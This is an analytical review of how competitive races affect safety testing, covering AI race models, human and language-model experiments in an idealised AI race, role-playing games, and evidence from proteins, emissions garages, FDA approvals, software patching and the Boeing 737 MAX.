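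Suppose the firm has three equally strong rivals who will build AGI whatever it does, and that dropping out would not change the risk. If it stays in, it has a one-in-four chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 0.25 × 6 − 8 = −6.5. Dropping out would give it −8, so it stays in, although it would prefer that nobody raced. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms race "because other firms are racing". The three economists think this may help explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development.

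Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the same critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety in a market with few firms, because developers can then spend more on both safety and capability. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A plausible reason is that firms spend money to protect a prize they value, and those racing only because others do have less to protect. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with very few developers.

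Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. When one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, the others slow only part of the way to that pace, and in some markets, if one lab slows slightly, the others speed up.

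In the invented example, the expected loss from catastrophe is 8 whether the firm races or drops out, so it has no effect on the decision. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, builds a model on this point, in which two states decide when to deploy an AGI whose economic value fluctuates. Uncertainty normally favours waiting, because an investor who waits can avoid an expensive mistake. But waiting doesn't protect a state if its rival deploys a dangerous AGI, because the state that waited suffers the same ruin and gets almost none of the economic value. The "suicide region" is Tan's name for the range of conditions in which both states deploy despite expecting a net loss.

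Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race if it fell short of total ruin. A better outcome for whoever comes second could slow it, and so could a large enough loss that falls only on the party that causes the harm. Limits on liability would make it hard to impose such a loss on a company.

Tan's argument depends on the danger being the same whether or not a state waits. If waiting calms the rival, or gives researchers time to make the technology safer, the expected loss is smaller for those who wait and no longer cancels out when the two choices are compared. In Gan's model, for instance, each lab's speed adds to the total risk, so a lab gains some safety by slowing down. Tan's conclusion fits best where one competitor's delay would barely affect when the technology arrives or how safe it is. This may be nearly true for any one developer when several are only weeks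 apart.

### When it helps to know about a rival

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about teams' capabilities makes races more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster in the table is zero if neither team knows how capable either of them is, and 42% if both know. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has little reason to think that cutting safety precautions will change the result. When the teams can see that they are nearly level, even a small cut could decide the race.

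Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this conclusion depends on how predictable the race is. In the earlier model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a state with score k₁ the following chance of beating a state with score k₂:

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is very small, winning is mostly luck, so neither state gives up any safety. As m grows without limit, the highest score always wins, and the leader's safety is again the smaller of 1 and its lead divided by enmity.

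In the model's main illustration, letting states know each other's capabilities is more dangerous than letting each know only its own when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, exceeds about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, openness is safer. Openness can make states reckless by revealing that they are almost level, but it can also reveal that they are far apart, so both can take fewer risks.

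Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The episode is a good example of fear based on a false belief about a rival. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the missile counts don't show how carefully each side tested its missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

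The effect of a large gap between competitors can depend on how hostile they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier research in which a wider gap between states raised the risk if they were very hostile and lowered it if they were less hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind holds off deploying a risky technology unless it catches up.

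These models are about knowing what a rival can do, whereas two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh are about seeing what a rival is doing, which usually helps. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety knowledge is. At levels in between, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

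*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology, where a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will push the technology. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival stopping soon afterwards. When each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops, finding out faster can at first make matters worse, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

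For AI companies, this suggests that the kind of information they disclose matters as much as the amount. Competitors can use a benchmark score to judge how close they are. A credible report that a company is still testing, or has postponed a launch, gives them some reason to think they have time to wait. Developers publish benchmark scores far more readily than evidence about their schedules, but these models imply that they should do roughly the reverse in a close race.

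### Short races and weak tests

Most of these models calculate the best choice for a well-informed competitor. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead use an evolutionary model, in which behaviour spreads if it does better than the alternatives. They find that the length of the race is crucial, and that developers who ignore safety win when one developer could soon reach a dominant position. In an article for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate, and that applying the same rule to short and long races would sometimes produce poor results.

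The journal version of *To Regulate or Not* points out that the consequences of believing in a race can make the race real, even if there wasn't one to begin with. For example, a developer that wrongly thinks the race will end next year may cut its safety work now, and its rivals may then have a real reason to hurry.

None of these papers describes the tests themselves. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, supply that missing part. They put dangers on a single scale of severity and treat the worst danger that testers find as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. Since testers can miss things, this estimate is a minimum. In the simplest case, where the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of failing to notice that a model has passed a threshold is

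e^(−rd)

where e is again the mathematical constant, r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far past the threshold the model has gone.

If r is 2 and the model is one unit past the threshold, testers have a 14% chance of failing to detect this. If r is 1, the chance is 37%, and the model must be two units past the threshold before the chance falls to 14%. Testers with weaker tests therefore underestimate the danger and discover it later.

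New models reach levels of danger for which few tests exist, so developers have to keep investing in harder tests to maintain the same sensitivity. Bova and colleagues argue that competition can prevent this investment from building up, or prevent decision-makers from acting on sound test results. They illustrate these failures with simulations but do not derive how much a competing company would choose to spend on testing. Their work therefore gives more support to the claim that neglected testing misses hazards than to the claim that competition causes the neglect.

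### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Many race models award a single large prize to one winner, whereas AI companies release new products every few months and several earn billions of dollars at the same time. A company that launches second loses some sales but can try again with its next release. A small lead matters less in such a market, so the models of Polborn and of Emery-Xu and colleagues would both predict that companies take more care.

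But firms can race even without a single prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms earn profits throughout, and they still race when the danger is low. Having only one winner can even make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's technology can also cause the disaster. Each side's precautions then prevent only part of the risk, so both take fewer.

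Another common assumption is that safety work always slows a team down. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, subtract every unit of safety from a team's score. Some safety work at AI companies takes time or computing power, but automated tests and internal use of a model during testing can limit the delay. If precautions slow a team only slightly, the race resembles one with a large μ, in which teams have little to gain from skimping on safety.

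"Safety" also means different things in different models. Polborn uses it to mean restrictions on what the technology may do, and Fudenberg and Koh use it to mean holding back development. Neither is a measure of time spent testing. Gan fixes each lab's safety work at 5% of its computing power, so labs race only by doing more capability research. When Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25%, the labs increase capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the faster race cancels part of the benefit. A company could therefore increase its safety budget and still be giving in to competitive pressure.

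Race models also usually assume that a disaster harms all competitors equally. That is reasonable for a catastrophe that threatens everyone. But if a chatbot leaks customers' data, the company that released it suffers most and its rivals may gain customers, so the company has a stronger reason to test than a race model would suggest. Race models therefore fit catastrophes better than everyday failures, which the industry has much more experience with.

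Even where the assumptions hold, nobody has measured enmity between AI companies or how decisive their race is, so modellers choose these values, and their choices can determine the result. In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stage of development, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that competing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, then set the strength of the competition to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether companies are in one. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

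The models also treat a company as a single decision-maker. They leave out disagreements between launch and testing teams, and they don't account for every way executives can misjudge a rival's plans. Better measurements would not remove all of the uncertainty either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two identical firms with identical incentives may either race or hold back at intermediate levels of danger, depending on what each expects the other to do.

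## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Race models calculate what competitors would do if they followed certain rules. In experiments and role-playing games, researchers put people into a race and record what they do. Researchers can also set the rewards and risks, which they cannot do at a real AI company.

### An AI race for a two-pound prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the subject. Paid volunteers played a simple online race in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth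 £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points (about 3p) more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did, but it risked a "setback" at the end that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It was equal to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

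The table shows how many points players would earn on average if they made the same choice in every round. The last row shows what the volunteers did from the second round on.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
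| Volunteers' choices that were Unsafe | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, pairs who stayed safe would have earned far more than pairs who did not, but the volunteers still chose Unsafe more than half the time. One possible reason is that a player who expects an unsafe rival earns more by being unsafe too. The player would earn 27 points instead of 5 when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 7 instead of 5 when it is 90%.

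Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also measured each volunteer's general appetite for risk beforehand by asking them to pick one of six gambles. They expected this to predict choices in the race, but it did not.

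The group with a 10% maximum chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added this group later, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

### Following a rival's lead

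After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Patterns found this way may be due to chance, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, and this was the clearest pattern in the results. In the fullest regression, among players who had just played Safe themselves and were roughly level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after their rival chose Unsafe (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That is equivalent to a 50% chance becoming 65%. A simpler regression, which averages over all situations, gives odds 2.3 times as high.

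The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113).

The effect of position also depends on the players' last moves. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients in the same regression add up to +0.17, so a bigger lead went with slightly more unsafe play. The two regressions that estimate a single effect of position for all situations also give positive estimates, but neither is statistically significant. By contrast, the link with the rival's last move is positive and significant in every version of this regression that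 includes it.

When unsafe moves are faster, players who like taking risks tend to get ahead, so many of the leaders will be risk-takers. This could hide a tendency for people to take more risks when they are losing. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly choosing which players start ahead and which start behind.

Even the link with the rival's behaviour is less certain than the figure of 0.607 makes it seem. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline, and in it both results narrowly miss the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057 for the rival's last move and 0.064 for position). The two players in a pair share a history, so one player's last move may predict the other's next move even if the other isn't reacting to it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these results as cause and effect.

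The setback rule is another problem because it gave players who were far behind a good reason to choose Unsafe even if they had no fear of falling behind. A player who lost the race kept the points from each round, however unsafely they had played, so someone far behind could take the extra 1.4 points a round with little danger of a setback. A real company that launches second still has to deal with the consequences if its model is dangerous.

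### Competition compared with no competition

Every volunteer in the race had a rival. Some might have chosen the Unsafe option just as often without one, because it paid more in each round. The experiment therefore cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices. Testing that would require a second group playing for similar rewards without an opponent.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested whether competition affects moral behaviour, though not in AI or safety. They had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on this question, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the competitive or non-competitive version of one of the experiments. About half of the experiments measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity or gifts to charity.

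Competition made people behave slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations on average. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had competed would behave worse roughly 52% of the time.

The results also depended heavily on the design of the experiment. The true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly showed no clear evidence of harm. A single experiment with one set of rules, such as the AI race, is therefore a weak basis for a general claim about competition.

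### Older experiments on patent races

Economists have studied races in the laboratory for decades, usually to learn how firms compete for patents. Players spend money on research, and the first to reach the goal wins a prize. These experiments have no safety option, but they show how people respond to being ahead or behind.

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested an economic model of a patent race that has several stages and in which luck affects how fast research advances. The model predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower and that the race will turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widens. In the experiment, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

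In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races with 94 people in Montreal. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and the second unit of effort cost three times as much as the first. The first to collect 16 points won a prize worth five Canadian dollars. Players who were level made the most effort, averaging about 1.7, compared with 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers.

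Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018) in which stronger competition led firms that were level to spend more on research and firms that were behind to spend less. These results fit Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that races are most intense when they are close, but not the idea that competitors always try harder when they are losing. In Kassab and Xie's races, a player who started at least two points behind had good reason to give up, because trying to catch up was expensive and unlikely to work.

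Followers may still take risks, however. Fernández Domingos and Han review experiments on contests in which people choose how much risk to take, and report that players often take more when they have little chance of winning or when the winner gets most of the reward. A person who is behind may therefore make less honest effort but be more willing to try a risky shortcut. If AI companies behave similarly, the danger will come from laggards that can easily catch up by skipping precautions. A company that is behind because it has too few chips would gain much less from shorter tests. But contest results vary with the rules and with whether a player has won or lost before.

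### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the AI race against copies of themselves. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, compares the models with the human volunteers. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%.

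GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but its choices followed different patterns. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move from the state of the race. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight in the predictions for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people changed their behaviour very little.

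When the prompt described the company's executive as a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious person, the rate of unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's choices in the race are therefore poor evidence of a stable attitude to risk.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with more players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results are weak evidence on whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding players also changed the rewards and the length of the prompt.

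It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. In another test, they replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the same game in different stories. The story affected the choices when P meant safe but not when Q did.

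The audit did not cover the seven models in the main comparison, which may understand the race much better. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and do not treat the models as substitutes for people. They also recalculated the earlier human results and got almost exactly the same coefficients. This rules out a simple calculation error, but it is not a replication because they used the same data.

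### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Simulation games are much less controlled than experiments, but they represent richer situations. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies, typically the United States, China and one large firm from each country, in a scenario that spans years. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. They can negotiate, spy on each other and keep some actions secret. If a team builds an AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

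*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and AI companies arranged four of the games for their own people.

Teams playing companies often stressed safety when they talked to governments but gave it a low priority in their own research. Teams pursuing the most advanced AI tended to put most of their effort into capability, then rushed to add the missing safety research at the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the person running it explicitly gave the team about to deploy such a system the option to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players were already worried about AI safety.

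This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies of people putting safety work second during a race. But players also showed restraint. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that some may have done so cynically, to gain influence. In some games, players agreed to pause before anyone built the most advanced AI, which often prevented a catastrophe. Restraint therefore came while teams could still negotiate, not when one team had a finished system and had to decide alone whether to hold it back. Even then, teams often broke their agreements in secret.

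The rules may have produced some of this behaviour. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited would have had little or no time left to benefit. The games also lacked a comparison group in which a company faced no rivals.

The evidence from the games is informal too. The three people who ran the games had also helped design them, and they wrote the paper partly from memory. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Their claim that no team delayed is specific enough to be informative, but they don't say how many teams left safety research until late.

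Players were also acting, so someone playing a technology company does what they think such a company would do, and may exaggerate for the sake of a good story. When people from AI companies take part, their choices at least show how insiders imagine their industry would behave under pressure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report whether those four games went differently from the others.

### From small bonuses to boardrooms

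Volunteers in the AI race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5, and it is not obvious in which direction such a small sum biases the results. People may take risks with £2 that they would never take with a company. But an executive who wins a real race also gains vastly more than a volunteer does, so both the temptation and the possible loss are larger.

Differences in who gets hurt and who decides may matter more. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A dangerous AI model can harm customers and strangers, which might make a conscientious executive more careful or a selfish one less so. The volunteers also decided alone and had two minutes for each move. A board can take weeks, hear from its safety staff and ask for more evidence. That gives someone a chance to object, although the others may not listen.

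The experiment's biggest limitation is that players could not test anything. The screen showed them their exact risk, and they only had to decide whether to accept it. Companies test their models because they do not know how dangerous the models are. Someone who accepts a known 30% risk in order to win might still pay to find out about an unknown one, while someone who avoids known risks might prefer not to find out. The experiment therefore measures willingness to take risks in a race, which is related to the priority people give to testing but is not the same.

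The percentages in these experiments don't measure how often AI companies cut corners. The way participants responded to each other is more likely to carry over to companies. If volunteers with no careers or investors to worry about tend to match a rival's haste, executives who watch their competitors closely may do so too. Visible caution by one company could then also slow the others down, as some race models predict.

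Researchers could test much of this with a modest change to the experiment. Only some players would face a rival, but the rewards would be the same for all. Players would not know their risk at the start but could give up a round of progress to measure it. If those with a rival measured their risk less often, that would be direct evidence that competition reduces testing, at least among volunteers. Running the same experiment with managers who approve product launches would show whether people with experience of such decisions respond differently.

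## Measured effects of competition on testing in other industries

The volunteers in the AI race experiment risked a few pounds and had nothing to test. Economists have measured how carefully some scientists, garages and software companies, whose income is at stake, check their work when they have rivals. AI development has no comparison group that does the same work with less competition or none, but several of these studies include one.

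### Scientists racing to publish first

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a protein's structure gets most of the credit, and teams usually can't see how far their rivals have got. A team that takes longer tends to produce a more accurate structure. Scientists deposit their structures in the public Protein Data Bank, which gives each one standard quality scores, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve.

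Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew before starting work to predict how often other researchers would cite each of about 20,000 protein structures. They compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Promising proteins were over 60% more likely to attract competing teams. University and company scientists finished the structures of promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

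To check whether promising proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Their work also got worse as proteins became more promising, but much less than other teams' work did. If competition explains this difference, it made promising structures about 0.4 standard deviations worse and shortened the work on them by more than four months. On the least promising proteins, which attract few rivals, the two kinds of team did about equally good work.

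This comparison assumes that promising proteins are harder than others by the same amount for both kinds of team. That may not be quite true, because the structural-genomics groups mostly worked on smaller, simpler proteins, but adjusting for size barely changes the estimate. In a more direct comparison, structures that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein think no difference in quality appeared because scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which a later count of actual rivals captures poorly. That is plausible, and fear of rivals is also what matters for AI companies, but it leaves the evidence on quality indirect.

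Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that the chance of another team working on it was either below 10% or above 90%. The 309 who answered expected to spend 17 months on the project if a rival was unlikely and 11 months if one was likely. When a rival was likely, they also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions such as repeating key experiments. A larger survey of other sciences gave broadly similar results.

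The scientists said they would cut their schedules by a third but drop only a few of their planned checks. They may have meant to do the remaining checks less thoroughly or to save time on other things, or they may have overstated how careful they would be. About one in ten of the biologists invited took part, and people may not do in a real project what they say they would do in an imaginary one. Still, the result suggests that a company which halves its testing time does not necessarily halve the amount of testing.

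Time is an even worse measure for comparing different organisations. The structural-genomics groups on average deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other teams, partly because they often didn't write a paper, so their speed doesn't show that they checked less.

Later researchers produced better structures of the same proteins, which closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality between the original structures and what Hill and Stein estimate scientists would have produced without the race. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

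### Garages that decide whether a car is too dirty

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer may be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a station (about two city blocks) raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to about one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood, made the effect slightly larger.

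The number of nearby stations might affect pass rates for reasons other than competition, such as mechanics learning tricks from one another. So Bennett and colleagues looked separately at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of the New York City police. These stations have no customers to lose, and the estimates imply that their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra station nearby. This makes it unlikely that areas with more stations simply have cleaner cars, but it also suggests that fleet vehicles in those areas differ in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

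A difference in the test's rules for older and newer cars provides better evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored data just before the inspection, which leaves some of its sensors marked as not ready. The rules allowed two such sensors in cars from 2000 or earlier but only one in newer cars, which made faults in newer cars much harder to hide this way. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones. Competition seems to have corrupted the test mainly where mechanics could easily manipulate it.

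New stations reacted about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did. Many were struggling to survive, since 40% closed within a year. This fits the idea that firms become less careful when they fear for their survival, though a new station also has fewer customers to lose if the state suspends its licence.

Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates and did not observe it directly, and stations did not choose their locations at random. Competition is also only part of the problem, since one more nearby rival adds little to the overall level of fraud. Earlier studies, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that garages in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed an older kind of test.

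### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Neither of these studies shows whether hurried checks let dangerous products through. The best-known evidence on that comes from a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA large fees in return for quicker decisions. At the time of the study, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

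In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that about 14% of drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA could not reproduce the figures, and that a senior FDA official objected to the comparison because the agency approves most new drugs on or shortly before the deadline.

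Carpenter then corrected the numbers. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates of safety problems as 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others. A drug counted as having a safety problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. Carpenter admitted missing four or five of these warnings but said the FDA had also missed some, and stood by the conclusion.

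The correction reduced the difference from almost fivefold to threefold. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes can change the result noticeably. Reviewers may also approve the straightforward drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the deadline. In that case, the drugs approved just before it would have caused more problems even if the FDA had been given another year to review them.

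The study gives some support to the last step of the argument, that less time leads to more missed hazards, although a questionable drug could cause both the late decision and the later warning. The study is not about competition, because the FDA has no competitor that approves drugs.

### Software companies and security flaws

Competition can also make companies respond faster to danger. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared how quickly software companies fixed security flaws shared by many companies' products and flaws shared by only a few. A company released its fix sooner when more of its rivals had the same flaw.

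Arora and colleagues found that how fast a company fixed a flaw also depended on whether it shared the flaw with firms in a different market, which could not take its customers. This is probably because publishing a fix draws attention to the flaw, so customers and hackers soon learn which companies have not fixed it. Some of the pressure to be quick may therefore come from exposure rather than the fear of losing sales.

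Even within software, more competition does not reliably produce faster security fixes. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, examined ten years of security fixes for web browsers, which are free to use and earn money from advertising. Browser makers fixed flaws faster when fewer companies held most of the market, though the benefit was smaller for a company that was too dominant.

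A company can also be good at fixing flaws after release because it neglects to look for them beforehand. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) describes a mathematical model in which the company that offers its customers the most value releases its product early, with more bugs, and then spends more on fixing them. Customers in the model prefer this because they can use the product sooner. A fast fix is therefore poor evidence that a company tested its product properly before selling it, though it is good evidence that the company takes known dangers seriously.

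### What customers can see, and who pays the tester

Companies compete on what their customers notice and care about. A company that doesn't fix a known security flaw puts its own customers at risk, and once the flaw is public, they can find out and have a reason to switch to a rival that fixes it. At a New York garage, by contrast, the driver sees only the result of the emissions test and usually wants the car to pass. The extra pollution from lenient testing mostly harms other people, who have no say in which garage the driver uses.

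Scientists rushed the protein structures that faced the most competition, even though anyone can look up a structure's quality scores, because they earn most of the credit by publishing first. Making quality visible improves safety only if the people who hand out the rewards care more about the quality they can see than about getting the product early.

When the organisation being tested chooses and pays the tester, competition between testers can make the testing worse. Bennett and colleagues mention a 2011 study of bond-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts and are paid by the borrowers they rate. After a third agency entered the market, ratings rose and became less accurate. The fleet stations in New York were in roughly the opposite position. They had little to gain by pleasing anyone, and having more stations nearby did not make them more lenient.

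Some carmakers have also cheated on the emissions tests their cars must pass. Volkswagen installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared carmakers' actual emissions with how much competition they faced, measured by market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers. Carmakers that faced more competition tended to cheat more. As with the garages, most of the harm fell on people who were not part of the sale.

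### The Boeing 737 MAX

Statistical studies rarely show what happens inside a company, but official investigators can read internal documents and question staff. The US House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating Boeing's 737 MAX after two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had started selling a more fuel-efficient version of the competing A320. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) devotes a section to competitive pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among the five main factors the committee identified. The others include faulty assumptions about the design and a "culture of concealment".

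House Democrats concluded that Boeing had sped up the 737 MAX's development schedule and that everyone working on the programme could see the pressure, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Some of their evidence of haste came from whistleblowers. The Democrats also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and from airlines and pilots. Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS, the software that could push the plane's nose down without their input.

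If pressure contributed to the crashes, it both shortened tests and gave the company a reason to keep quiet about anything that might lead to another review. When a company withholds such information, the regulator and the pilots have to make decisions without it.

The MAX also shows how a company can present a significant change as a small one. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), preliminary findings by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that the MAX was the twelfth version of the 737 and that the regulator approved it by amending an existing certificate. A company that can avoid extra scrutiny by calling its product an update has an incentive to do so, although aircraft makers also have good reasons to build on a proven design, and regulators have good reasons not to repeat every test.

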